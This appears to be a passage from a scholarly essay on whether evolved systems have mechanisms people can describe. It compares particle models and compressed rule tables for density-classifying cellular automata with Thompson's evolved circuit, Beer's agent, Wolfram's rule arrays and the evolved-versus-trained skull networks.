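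In one example, a strip of checkerboard inside a block of 0s closes up and vanishes while a border between 1s and 0s stands just to its left. In the generation-63 rule, the border is unaffected if it is at least four cells away. In the generation-16 rule, if the border is less than seven cells away, the collision pushes it to the right, which favours the 1s. A model that treats particles as points colliding in pairs leaves out this shift. That may help explain why the model does best on the last density rule, whose particles come closest to being points.

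### Predicting the improvements

The group also modelled six ancestors of rule A, including rule A itself. If the particle account explains why the rules improved, the model should predict the gain at each stage as well as the scores. The gains below come from subtracting each score from the next:

| Born in generation | Actual score | Predicted score | Actual gain | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
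| 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | – | – |
| 13 | 0.513 | 0.524 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 17 | 0.595 | 0.601 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| 18 | 0.691 | 0.747 | 0.096 | 0.146 |
| 33 | 0.735 | 0.765 | 0.044 | 0.018 |
| 64 (rule A) | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.040 | 0.010 |

The model ranks the rules correctly and closely predicts the gain at generation 17, when comparing regions replaced expanding blocks as the strategy. It overestimates the gain at generation 18. From generation 18 to rule A, the score rose by 0.084, but the model predicts a rise of only 0.028 because its score for generation 18 is already too high.

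Hordijk concludes in *Dynamics, Emergent Computation, and Evolution in Cellular Automata* that changes in a rule's particles can be directly related to changes in its score. That holds well for the earlier stages. The last gain came instead from rule A condensing fewer rows into the wrong majority than the generation-33 rule does. Those mistakes happen before the model starts, so it can at best reproduce them from its starting frequencies. The prediction for the generation-33 rule is 4 per cent too high, and Crutchfield and colleagues suspect that errors in estimating these frequencies are the cause.

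The GKL rule raises the same problem, because it has the same catalogue as the relative of rule A but scores about 0.05 higher. Two models with identical catalogues can make different predictions only if their starting frequencies differ. Any success in predicting that gap would therefore come from measurements of the first steps, which the particle account doesn't explain.

### Averages and individual rows

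Two systems can have the same average score and still fail on different rows. Suppose a rule and its model are each right on 77 per cent of rows. They agree on only 54 per cent of rows if their mistakes never fall on the same row, and on about 65 per cent if their mistakes are independent. The difference between matching scores and matching answers on each row also matters when researchers run an explanation in place of a neural network.

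The published scores can't show which of these is closer to the truth, because the model generates its own starting rows, with roughly the right mix of blocks and particles, instead of using the rows that the automaton classified.

An average can match for the wrong reasons, as with the generation-18 ancestor. The 1996 model placed particles at random, and its prediction came within 0.025 of the actual score, which the group described as very close agreement. Using the measured spacing made the model more realistic but increased the error to 0.052. The random spacing had probably lowered the prediction while the late start raised it, so the two errors partly cancelled.

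A more precise test would run the automaton on a row until it condenses, list the particles present with their positions and phases, and calculate the outcome from those. Repeating this over 10,000 rows would show how often the calculation matches the automaton's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. It would also separate errors in the starting frequencies from errors in the collisions. The results could then be compared with a simple baseline, such as predicting that the state with more cells at condensation will win. Neither paper reports such a comparison, so it isn't clear how much modelling the collisions adds to what is already visible in the condensed row.

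Crutchfield and colleagues traced several wrong answers by rules A and B on individual rows through the sequence of collisions that produced them, and the particles account for those answers. But they chose these rows as illustrations, so the results don't show how often the particle account is right. McShea and Hordijk add that Hordijk's dissertation contains several starting rows on which the answer is right or wrong depending on whether the particles have their real structure or the idealised one used in the model.

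A model could reach the right answers too quickly or too slowly. Crutchfield and colleagues say they also compared the predicted and actual average time to reach an answer, but their paper gives figures only for the scores.

The ten rules came from two runs of the genetic algorithm, and the group tested all of them on rows of 149 cells. Longer rows would be a demanding test, because the catalogue doesn't depend on row length. The group believes rule A's score falls on longer rows because of mistakes in the comparisons. If so, a model built from measurements on short rows should predict the fall. Hordijk's dissertation derives an expression for scaling the models to larger sizes and presents a proof of their correctness.

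## Where did the particle account miss what the rules did?

The particle model's numerical errors were mostly small. Particle catalogues are less reliable for judging whether two rules work alike. The GKL rule and the GP rule both do well on the density task, and their rule tables show that one is a special case of the other, but their catalogues suggest that they have little in common.

Andre, Bennett and Koza found the GP rule in 1996 by genetic programming, which evolves formulas instead of strings of bits. Crutchfield and colleagues estimate that the search took about 2,500 times as much computation as one of their own searches. The rule scored 0.828 at 149 cells, above rule A's score of about 0.78, but at 999 cells it scored 0.723 and was no longer ahead of rule A.

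A rule with d domains has up to d(d − 1) kinds of particle, because each domain can have any of the others on its right. The GKL rule has three domains and six kinds of particle. Marques-Pita and Rocha (2011), in *Schema Redescription in Cellular Automata*, identified at least ten domains in the GP rule, enough for 90 kinds.

### Compressing the two tables

Marques-Pita and Rocha compress a rule table with two symbols. The first, written #, marks an input that makes no difference. Suppose a cell holds 0, its right neighbour holds 1, and the cell three places to its right also holds 1. In the mirror image of the GKL rule this cell becomes 1, whatever the other four cells in the neighbourhood hold. The single line # # # 0 1 # 1 therefore replaces 16 entries in the table. (Reversing a row doesn't change how many 1s it has, so a rule and its mirror image have the same score.)

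These lines cover every case in which a cell changes. In all other cases it keeps its state.

| Rule | A 0 becomes 1 | A 1 becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GKL, mirrored | # # # 0 1 # 1 | 0 # 0 1 # # # |
| GP, first line | # # # 0 1 # 1 | 0 # 0 1 # # # |
| GP, second line | # # 1 0 # # 1 | 0 # # 1 0 # # |
| GP, third line | 1 # # 0 # # 1 | 0 # # 1 # # 0 |

The second symbol marks inputs that can swap places. All three GP lines for turning a 0 into a 1 require a 1 at the right end. They differ only in whether the other 1 is at the left end, the left neighbour or the right neighbour. Marking those three places as interchangeable merges the lines into one condition, which requires a 1 at the right end and in at least one of the three places. The condition for turning a 1 into a 0 is the same, but with left and right swapped and 0s and 1s swapped.

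The mirrored GKL rule has the same condition as the GP rule, except that the second 1 must be in the right neighbour. The GKL rule therefore changes the cell in 32 of the 128 table entries, and the GP rule changes it in those 32 and 24 more. Marques-Pita and Rocha measured scores of about 0.815 for the GKL rule and 0.822 for the GP rule. They suspect that the genetic program found something like the GKL formula and then replaced one of its terms with a choice of three, but this is a guess.

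### Why the GP rule has so many domains

The compressed table also explains the long list of domains. When the two ends of a neighbourhood agree, the GP rule gives the middle cell their value, whatever the five cells between them hold. If both ends are 1, a middle 0 becomes 1 because those two 1s are enough to change it. A middle 1 stays the same because it could change only if the left end were 0. The same reasoning applies when both ends are 0.

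In a row that repeats every six cells, the cell three places to the left always matches the cell three places to the right. Under the GP rule, every cell takes their shared value, so the whole pattern shifts by three cells intact. Any pattern that repeats every six cells is therefore a domain of the GP rule. There are 14 such patterns, counting all 0s, all 1s and the checkerboard, and they allow 182 kinds of particle. *Material Representations* (Rocha and Hordijk, 2005) lists eight domains for this rule besides all 0s and all 1s, and all eight belong to this family. The GKL rule doesn't preserve most of these patterns. For instance, it turns 000001 repeated into all 0s in one step.

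Many collisions between these domains change nothing of importance. Take a row with three regions, built from six-cell words on the same grid:

| | Left region | Middle region | Right region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the collision | 110100 | 010100 | 000100 |
| After the collision | 110100 | 100100 | 000100 |

The boundary that starts on the left is a change in the first cell of each word, and the one that starts on the right is a change in the second cell. The table makes the first boundary move right at three cells per step and the second move left at the same speed. When they meet, they pass through each other, because neither depends on the cells that the other changes. Each keeps its velocity and still marks the same change, but a catalogue would record two particles colliding and two different particles coming out, with four domains involved.

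Marques-Pita and Rocha found a collision in a run of the GP rule after which two particles moved just as the original two had. They attribute this to the wide gaps in the rule's conditions, which let separate patterns share a stretch of the row and update independently. They conclude that many of the rule's domains, perhaps most, are redundant.

Their evidence is a few diagrams and the form of the table. They didn't test the GP rule with its extra domains removed, but comparing it with the GKL rule comes close to that test. Changing 24 entries of the GP table gives the mirrored GKL rule, which has only three domains and scores less than one percentage point lower. A rule can therefore do nearly as well without the extra domains, though the GP rule may still make some use of them.

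Rocha and Hordijk had earlier interpreted the same domains in the opposite way, as a graded memory for different concentrations of 1s. Andre and colleagues also say the rule represents density in fine detail. The opposite interpretations could both be partly right. The 14 patterns have only seven densities, from no 1s to all 1s in steps of one sixth, so density might matter while patterns of equal density are interchangeable. Replacing one pattern with another of the same density mid-run would test this, but neither paper reports such a test.

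### The same catalogue with a different table

Catalogues can also make rules look more alike than they are. The close relative of rule A has the same catalogue as the GKL rule but scores about 0.04 lower. Its table differs from the mirrored GKL table in 31 entries, more than the GP rule's table, which differs from the mirrored GKL table in 24.

Compression helps here too. Three years earlier, Marques-Pita and Rocha, in *Conceptual Structure in Cellular Automata*, had studied a property they call process symmetry. A rule has it if reversing each condition for turning a 0 into a 1, and exchanging its 0s and 1s, gives the conditions for turning a 1 into a 0. Such a rule must be equally good at rows with mostly 0s and rows with mostly 1s, because the same operation pairs the two kinds of row. They measured the two scores separately, on 100,000 rows of each kind:

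| Rule | Symmetric? | Rows with mostly 0s | Rows with mostly 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GKL | yes | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| GP | yes | 0.822 | 0.825 |
| Relative of rule A | no | 0.844 | 0.702 |
| Best coevolved rule | no | 0.834 | 0.888 |

The relative of rule A does better than the GKL rule on rows with mostly 0s and much worse on the others. Das and colleagues had already blamed asymmetries that the catalogue leaves out, and these figures show how large the effect is. Of nine well-known density rules, six are symmetric. The other three all came from searches that alter individual bits of the rule table, and nothing in such a search keeps the two halves of the table matched.

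### The best coevolved rule

The last rule in the table came from coevolution, in which the training rows change along with the rules. Juillé and Pollack's version favoured rows whose densities best separated good rules from poor ones. Their best rule scored 0.863 at 149 cells, 0.822 at 599 and 0.804 at 999, higher than rule A at every length. Later searches have beaten it. Wolz and de Oliveira's *Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces* reports a few thousand rules that outperform the previous best, including one that scores about 0.889.

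The coevolved rule loses accuracy on longer rows faster than the GKL rule does. Crutchfield and colleagues say this appears to be because its domains are more complex and produce extra particles that persist, so the row never becomes all 0s or all 1s. If so, the additional failures should be rows that never reach an answer, whereas nearly all of rule A's failures are wrong answers. They give no count of these unfinished rows. The search method may also have contributed, since Pagie and Mitchell present evidence that coevolution can make good strategies less general.

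Compression helps less with this rule. Ferreira argued in 2002 that understanding why the coevolved rules do so well requires knowing the Boolean expressions behind them, and used another evolutionary search to find some. Marques-Pita and Rocha use their first symbol to reduce the best one to 21 conditions, 12 for turning 0s into 1s and 9 for the reverse. That is far shorter than 128 entries, but a strategy is harder to see in it than in the two lines for the GKL rule.

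They also tried to make the rule symmetric. When they kept its nine conditions for turning 1s into 0s and derived the others from them, the score fell to 0.73. The reverse gave 0.47. They then removed the twelve table entries that had no symmetric partner and tried all 4,096 ways of putting entries back in matched pairs. The best resulting rule scored about 0.85, treated both kinds of row equally, and had 24 conditions. They conclude from this rule and the one that scores 0.889 that better density rules have more conditions, each with fewer irrelevant inputs. The method therefore explains the simpler rules most clearly.

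### Are particles representations?

The Santa Fe group holds that particles carry information about the starting row, and if they do, they sound like representations. Mitchell argues in *A Complex-Systems Perspective on the "Computation vs. Dynamics" Debate in Cognitive Science* that a full account of cognition needs the languages of both computation and dynamics. Rocha and Hordijk credit her with suggesting that particles are representations, and they test this idea against criteria taken from genetics.

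Their model is DNA. Almost any sequence of its units is chemically possible, and the sequence makes little difference to how the molecule itself behaves. The cell's machinery reads the sequence through a code and uses it to build proteins, which are highly reactive. The cell can also copy or edit a gene without making the protein. From this they draw three requirements:

1. The information sits in inert structures, which the system can store, copy and rearrange without using their content. They call this dynamically incoherent memory.
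2. A code turns the stored information into something active, and a different code would have been possible.
3. What the code builds then organises itself, and selection favours the versions that work.

They analysed rules evolved for a task that rewards storage, to give particles a good chance of passing. The task splits the row into two halves and counts each half as "true" if it has more 1s than 0s. For the logical operation AND, the row must end as all 1s if both halves are true and as all 0s otherwise. The search began with 20 of the best known density rules and 80 random ones. It tested each rule on 50 rows for the density task and 50 rows for AND, half of which had "true" as the right answer.

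The best AND rule scored 0.839. It has the three domains of rule A and a fourth in which the pattern 110 repeats. The borders between this striped domain and regions of 0s or 1s can stay still, so a striped region can persist between them. The rule has three kinds of stationary particle, compared with one in rule A. A fast particle arriving from the right with 0s behind it turns the stripes into 0s, and one arriving from the left with 1s behind it turns them into 1s. Rocha and Hordijk interpret the stripes as a stored intermediate result that later signals resolve.

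They find the third requirement easy to meet, since the genetic algorithm supplies selection and the automaton organises itself. They accept the collision rules as a code because evolution can change them, as it did in producing the AND rule. But particles fail the first requirement. What a particle contributes depends on where it is and when it meets another particle. Even a stationary particle gives up its information only in a collision that destroys the particle. No separate machinery reads it, and nothing can copy it without also setting off its effects.

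This describes rule A accurately, since only the position of a β encodes the result of a comparison, so moving the β would change the result.

Whether this rules out representation depends on the definition. Rocha and Hordijk contrast their own with one from the philosopher John Haugeland, for whom a representation stands in for something absent and guides behaviour in its place, as part of a systematic scheme. Rule A's γ and μ arguably do that for a border that has disappeared. Rocha and Hordijk go further and deny that the collisions are computation in any traditional sense. But their first requirement is strict enough that it would also exclude an analogue device that compares two lengths by timing signals, which is roughly what rule A does. They accept the catalogue and agree that the particle model captures the main mechanism, but they warn against thinking of particles as symbols that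 could be stored and reread.

### From the rule table to the pattern

We can work out the GP rule's domains by hand from its table, but this is unusual. Pita (2026) points out in *How Local Rules Generate Emergent Structure in Cellular Automata* that the standard methods all run the automaton first and then look for structure in the record of the run. Epsilon-machines, complexity filters and measures of information transfer show what patterns a rule produces, but no general method shows how the entries in its table produce them.

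Pita starts from the same kind of compression, applied to the 256 elementary rules. Rule 18, for example, has five conditions. A cell becomes 0 if it holds 1, if both its neighbours hold 0, or if both neighbours hold 1. It becomes 1 if its neighbourhood is 001 or 100. Pita then considers two adjacent cells, whose neighbourhoods overlap in the two cells themselves. If the conditions that decide the two updates both mention the same shared cell, Pita calls the updates coupled, and otherwise decoupled.

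Four cells in a row contain the neighbourhoods of both middle cells, so there are only 16 cases to check. For each update, Pita uses the condition that leaves the most inputs irrelevant. Under rule 18, the middle cells of 0110 each become 0 because of their own state, regardless of the other cell, so their updates are decoupled. In 0010, the second cell becomes 1 partly because the third holds a 1, and that same 1 makes the third become 0, so the updates are coupled. Of the 16 cases, 11 are coupled and five are decoupled. Under rule 30, which also looks random, 12 are coupled, and the other four depend on which of two equally general conditions one picks.

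A finite-state machine then links the conditions along a row and checks for cycles that leave some cells unconstrained. It finds one for rule 18 and none for rule 30. This fits earlier findings, since rule 18 has a known domain and nobody has identified one for rule 30.

The cycle's link to rule 18's domain is weaker than it appears, because the cycle describes a row in which every second cell is 1 and the cells between can be anything. Rule 18 turns that row into all 0s in one step. In the known domain, every second cell is 0. Pita gets from the cycle to this domain by replacing each required 1 with the 0 that its condition outputs.

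The five decoupled cases don't match the domain closely either. They are 0000 and the four cases with 11 in the middle, and 11 never occurs inside the domain. If the domain's free cells are 0 half the time, a quarter of its four-cell windows are 0000. Pita found that 26 per cent of adjacent pairs were decoupled in simulation. So the measure mostly picks out patches of 0s within the domain, and most pairs in the domain are coupled.

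Across all the elementary rules, Pita groups those that differ only by reflection or by exchanging 0s and 1s, which leaves 88 classes:

| | At least one decoupled case | No decoupled case |
|---|---|---|
| Has a cycle with unconstrained cells | 46 | 11 |
| Has no such cycle | 20 | 11 |

Pita then ran each of the 88 rules from 50 random starts on 101 cells. The number of decoupled cases in a rule's table predicted the share of decoupled pairs in its runs, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean both measures put the rules in the same order). Part of this agreement is built in, as Pita acknowledges. The share of decoupled pairs is how often the decoupled cases turn up, so a rule with none must score zero and a rule with all 16 must score 100 per cent. Among the 46 rules with both features the correlation is still 0.83, but there too a rule with more decoupled cases will usually meet them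 more often. Four rules with at least two decoupled cases never showed one after the early steps.

Pita proposes that a rule can form self-sustaining domains only if it has at least one decoupled case, apart from rules where the independence is built into each condition. Rule 110 has no decoupled case, but particles move through its well-known repeating background. So the proposal can't cover domains in the usual sense, although it may hold for regions of independent cells.

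The method also can't identify chaotic rules, and it misses patterns that repeat over time, such as the background of rule 54, because it analyses one row at a time. It has not been applied to the evolved rules. At radius 2 and above, three neighbourhoods can overlap in ways that pairs may not capture, and at radius 3 the machine could have up to 729 states.

### What the particles explain that the tables don't

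The two lines for the GKL rule describe everything it does to a cell, but they don't show that it gets about 18 per cent of random rows wrong, or which ones. For rules A and B, errors on particular rows and rule B's bias followed directly from the particle velocities. Nobody has derived anything comparable from a compressed table.

Rules with similar tables can also perform very differently, as the generation-18 ancestor and its parent do. The tables for the GKL and GP rules match closely, but Crutchfield and colleagues report that the GKL rule keeps its high performance on longer rows, while the GP rule's score falls by about 0.1 between 149 and 999 cells.

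The list of domains at least includes a possible cause. The GP rule preserves the repeating pattern 001, which fits exactly into a ring of 999 cells but not into one of 149 or 599. A row that settles into this pattern will never reach an answer. Only a count of the failed rows would show how often that happens.

Marques-Pita and Rocha object to studying patterns without also studying the rules, and Marques-Pita calls the two approaches complementary. Rule tables are better for telling whether two rules are related and whether a rule favours one state. Finding out why a rule got a particular row of cells wrong still requires following the particles.

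## Do other evolved systems have mechanisms that people can describe?

Compressing a rule table and following its particles both depend on the fact that a cellular automaton's rule table and starting row determine everything that happens, so an explanation needs to cover nothing else. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit that lacks this property.

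### A circuit that depended on more than its wiring

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) gave a genetic algorithm control of a 10-by-10 corner of cells on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire. Each cell can read signals from its four neighbours, apply a simple logical function and pass on the result. A string of 1,800 bits sets every function and connection. The circuit had to hold its output at one voltage for a 1 kHz tone (1,000 cycles a second) and at another for a 10 kHz tone.

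Telling the two tones apart would be easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. A signal crosses a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. The program kept 50 designs per generation and loaded each onto the real chip. It then played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and scored the design by the difference in its average output voltage between the two tones. By about generation 4,100, the output had no visible faults.

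To find out which cells affected the circuit's performance, Thompson first removed from the circuit diagram everything with no wired path to the output, which was about half the cells and wires. A program then clamped cells at random, fixing their outputs at 0 or 1, and kept each clamp that did not lower the circuit's score. This left 32 cells that affected the score, including some that Thompson had already removed from the diagram. Clamping one of these had a severe effect even though no neighbouring cell used its output. Thompson suspected that such cells acted through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

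The clamping also showed a weakness of ablation. In the top-left corner, clamping a single cell lowered the score too little for the program to detect, but clamping the cells together did noticeable damage. Thompson had to check those cells by hand, watching the output on an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

Temperature and position on the chip also affected the circuit, though neither appears on any diagram. The circuit worked over the ten-degree range of temperatures that had occurred during the search and began to fail outside it. When Thompson loaded the same bits into a different region of the same chip, the score fell by about 7 per cent. Another 100 generations of evolution restored it.

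Thompson later returned to the circuit with Paul Layzell and got much further in explaining it. They first treated every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate, which let them divide the circuit into three parts, A, B and C. Whenever the input wave switches from low to high, the gates in A and B settle into fixed values within 20 billionths of a second. C, which contains the output, also doesn't change during this time. The output changes only after the input falls again, and it settles within 200 billionths of a second.

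So the output depended on how long the input was high (50 millionths of a second for one tone, 500 for the other), although the circuit was inactive for nearly all of that time. Thompson and Layzell found this inactivity hard to believe and checked it in several ways. Power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They monitored at least one signal from every feedback loop and saw no activity. They also built a detector on the chip for pulses too short to observe from outside, and it found none.

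Thompson and Layzell found the next clue in the circuit's ancestors. The earliest ancestor that responded to frequency oscillated after each pulse, at one of two rates depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its parent always oscillated at the slower rate. The two had identical logic diagrams, so the difference came from something the diagrams leave out. Thompson and Layzell then found similar oscillations in part A of the final circuit. Parts B and C convert a difference in the first 100 billionths of a second of these oscillations into a steady output, and a simulation reproduced that step. The cells with no wired path to the output lie on or beside the route from A to the other parts, where they affect the timing of signals along it.

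They never found out how the length of the pulse sets the starting state of part A. Neither simulations of the whole circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced this effect. Their best guess was that some unidentified part of the chip slowly gains or loses charge during the pulse.

The explanation was useful even with this gap. An engineer would worry that a circuit this strange might work for weeks and then fail. Thompson and Layzell could argue that this was very unlikely, because every high half-cycle of the input resets the circuit to the same stable logic state. Making that argument required understanding the reset but not the timing.

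### Explaining an agent together with its surroundings

Randall Beer wrote down every equation that governs the agents he evolved, so they involve no unknown physics, but they are still hard to explain. In the case he analysed most fully, published in 2003, a simulated agent slides left and right along the floor of a box while an object falls from above. The agent has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Beer calls such tasks minimally cognitive, meaning that they require the simplest behaviour that still raises questions of interest to cognitive science.

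The agent has seven distance sensors and a small neural network that runs in continuous time. The state y of each neuron changes according to an equation of the form

τ dy/dt = −y + (weighted outputs of other neurons) + (input from outside),

where τ sets how quickly the neuron responds. A genetic algorithm chose the weights and the other constants. The sensors' readings depend on where the object is relative to the agent, which depends on how the agent has moved, which depends on the network. The network's output therefore keeps changing its own input, and someone who studied the network alone would not know what input to give it.

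Beer treated the network, the body and the falling object as one system and analysed it with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time. To illustrate the idea, imagine a much simpler agent whose sideways distance from the object is x. If the loop through sensors, network and motion makes x change at the rate −x, every starting distance shrinks towards zero and the agent catches the object. If the rate is +x, any nonzero distance grows and the agent moves away. The agent can therefore respond differently to a circle and a diamond if the two shapes produce opposite signs. No single part of the network has to store the word "circle" or make the decision, because the whole loop produces the difference.

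The real agent's behaviour is more complicated. It moves back and forth beneath the object before settling there or leaving. Beer explained this behaviour at three levels: the motion of the whole coupled system, what the agent and the environment each contribute to that motion, and the properties of the neurons that produce the agent's contribution. He argued that the result challenges the traditional idea that such behaviour depends on internal representations.

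The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called the analysis a "tour de force". He pointed out that catching one shape and avoiding another seems to involve separate steps, such as identifying the object and then choosing a movement, and that Beer wanted to show that the dynamical approach could explain such behaviour too.

This explanation is closer to the particle account than to a parts list, because timing also decides the answer in rule A. Rule A is easier to follow because its particles are separate objects, so a person can trace one comparison and ignore the rest of the row, whereas everything in Beer's agent interacts all the time. The analysis of the agent succeeded partly because there were so few variables, and a picture of all the possible motions becomes much harder to draw as neurons are added.

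### Wolfram's rule arrays

Thompson and Beer each explained a good part of what they had evolved. Stephen Wolfram, who has studied cellular automata since the early 1980s, doubts that such explanations are possible in general. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he evolved rule arrays as a simplified model of neural networks. A rule array is like a cellular automaton, except that each cell has its own rule at each step, chosen from a short list such as elementary rules 4 and 146.

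The search changed the rule at one position at a time and kept each change unless it made the result worse. For one task, the pattern grown from a single black cell had to survive for exactly 50 steps. For another, the array had to compute a function f(x), with x given by the position of one black cell in the first row and f(x) by the position of the black cell in the last row. After 50,000 mutations the array came close. Wolfram looked at the patterns it produced along the way and saw no "identifiable mechanism", and the arrays just seemed to happen to give the right results.

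Wolfram attributes this to computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to learn the outcome of many processes is to run every step. On this view, a search through random changes picks out irreducible processes that happen to fit the task, and nobody should expect a general account of how the results work. Wolfram allows for "pockets" of reducibility, where simpler descriptions hold, but doubts that people will learn much from them about how a trained system processes information.

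Wolfram wrote the rule table of elementary rule 30 as a logical formula and laid the formula out as a rule array. The resulting array is easy to follow, but it is larger than those that evolution finds and considerably larger than the smallest array that does the same job. So a search that finds small solutions will not necessarily find readable ones.

The larger claim is based on looking at pictures, which is weak evidence that no mechanism exists. Rule 18's domain and the clock method that Nanda and colleagues found are both hard to see without the right analysis. Wolfram also mapped how each possible single change would affect the result. Like Thompson's clamps, these maps show which positions matter but not what any of them does.

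Irreducibility doesn't show that a system lacks a mechanism people can describe. It concerns predicting exactly what the system will do, whereas an explanation can leave out most of the detail. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld made this objection to Wolfram's earlier work in 2004. They showed that irreducible automata can become predictable when one groups the cells into blocks and ignores the fine detail. One of their examples was rule 110, which can in principle run any computer program. The particle model likewise predicts most scores fairly well without tracking individual cells.

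Still, rule arrays may have fewer describable mechanisms to find than the evolved automata. Domains depend on the same rule applying everywhere, and in a rule array the next cell may follow a different one. The tasks are also much narrower. An array that makes one pattern last 50 steps has to work for only one starting row, so choices that happen to work for that row are enough. Rule A must handle any of 2¹⁴⁹ possible rows with only 128 bits, too few to store an answer for each.

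Wolfram's work on ordinary cellular automata also suggests that people can describe the mechanisms of some evolved systems. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* evolves a single rule, applied everywhere, to produce patterns that last as long as possible and then die out. Here Wolfram does write of "different mechanisms", which typically appear in a simple form and become more elaborate as the search goes on. But not all the long-lived patterns look designed. A full search of about two billion rules of one type found a pattern lasting 151 steps that looks as if someone had designed it, and another lasting 308 steps that seems to die out by coincidence. Because the search covered every rule of that type, we can't explain the untidy solution by saying that evolution missed a neater one that lasts as long.

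I therefore think Wolfram's result shows that no mechanism was visible in the arrays. Nobody has yet ruled out a mechanism in the function-computing array.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The other three cases leave open whether a system that is hard to explain could have done the same job in a clearer way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question with two neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one evolved and the other trained by gradient descent.

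Each network takes the coordinates of one pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. A researcher can also plot any neuron's output at every pixel, giving an image of what that neuron computes over all possible inputs.

The evolved network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the program made the next set by changing the networks that produced them. It altered weights and occasionally added neurons and connections, so the networks grew from a small start. Nobody set a target; people kept whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent eventually led to a picture of a skull.

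Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network as an equivalent one with regular layers. They then gave the layered version new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The two pictures look identical, but the neurons in the two networks produce different patterns. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the two halves of the picture don't match until the output, after 12 layers.

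Varying a single weight also shows the difference. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. Varying a weight in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that make no sense as changes to a skull.

Kumar and colleagues call what they found in the trained network a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one idea, such as symmetry, with several separate mechanisms where one would do. "Entangled" means that features that should vary independently affect one another. For example, changing a person's hair colour also changes the trees in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent features stay separate. They hypothesize that training towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tends to produce the fractured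 kind, perhaps in large language models too.

Looking at single neurons could miss tidy features spread over groups of neurons. Kumar and colleagues also tried another way of combining the neurons and varied many weights at once in random directions, and the trained network still looked disorganised. They repeated the comparison on two more Picbreeder images, with similar results. For their figures, they chose weight changes that showed both networks at their best, but they also published the full set.

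The evidence about language models is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence of separate mechanisms for the same addition. But a single mechanism that received poorer input in one case could fail in the same way, so the answers alone can't distinguish the two explanations. GPT-4 got both sums right, but Kumar and colleagues say this doesn't rule out separate mechanisms, since the trained skull network also gives perfect output.

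*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in causal terms. Two networks can produce the same outputs and still respond differently to interventions. By this definition, ablations and weight changes are the right evidence, and test scores can't reveal the problem.

### Is gradient descent to blame?

The two skull networks differ in their wiring as well as in the search that produced them. The evolved network's wiring is unusually sparse and grew along with the picture, whereas the trained network started with every connection available. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) separated these factors by keeping the evolved network's wiring, giving the remaining weights new random values and training those by gradient descent. Many of the neurons now showed left-right symmetry, although the result was less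 orderly than the original.

They also got closer to the evolved network without copying its wiring. They took an ordinary trained network, repeatedly removed neurons whose images nearly duplicated another neuron's, and retrained the rest. In one case this cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical features. Three standard pruning methods did not produce such features at the same size. The best number of layers also differed from picture to picture.

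Kumar and colleagues score how factored a representation is by changing each weight slightly, asking a vision-language model whether the picture still shows a skull, and calculating the fraction of weights for which it does. A weight that does nothing would also raise the score. The score therefore measures how robust the picture is to small changes in the weights, which is only part of what they mean by a factored representation.

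*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) used vision-language models instead of Picbreeder's human visitors to select images, and they bred a cruder skull. Changing the network's weights altered the picture fairly smoothly, and it mostly remained a skull, but no single weight controlled the eyes or the mouth. This result comes from one network, which falls between the other two.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent and added a second objective. (Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the original hypothesis.) A small auxiliary network compresses the main network's activity and then reconstructs it. Training penalises the main network for whatever the small one reconstructs badly, which favours regular patterns. The small network learns only from the patterns it already reconstructs best, because it might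 otherwise adapt to the irregular ones and remove the pressure on the main network to make them more regular.

On a Picbreeder butterfly, this gave neurons with visibly more regular images. On division modulo 97, a task similar to the addition task that Nanda and colleagues studied, the fastest version reached 99 per cent accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. Gradient descent can therefore be steered towards more regular solutions, at least in small networks. However, faster generalisation on the division task doesn't show that a person would find the network easier to explain.

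These differences matter in practice if they affect what happens when a network has to change. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks on some of their inputs, first towards a new pattern and then back to the old one, and checked how the networks handled the inputs left out of retraining. Networks with unified representations forgot much less, provided the new pattern fitted how they were organised.

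Their simplest example is the function |x|, which a network can compute as a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x), with a = b = 1. If one weight controls both a and b, retraining the network to have a steeper slope for positive x makes both sides steeper, and training it back restores both. If a and b are separate weights, the representation is fractured, but retraining on positive x never changes b, so the output for negative x stays the same. In this case at least, fracture alone does no harm, and forgetting occurs only if the two sides are also entangled.

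### What favours describable parts?

Reuse looks like the best explanation for why people can describe some evolved mechanisms. Rule A applies one table at every cell, so a given kind of boundary behaves the same way everywhere and is worth naming. The evolved skull network computes symmetry once and uses it for both halves of the face. A rule array can do something different at every position, and nothing in Wolfram's search favours reuse.

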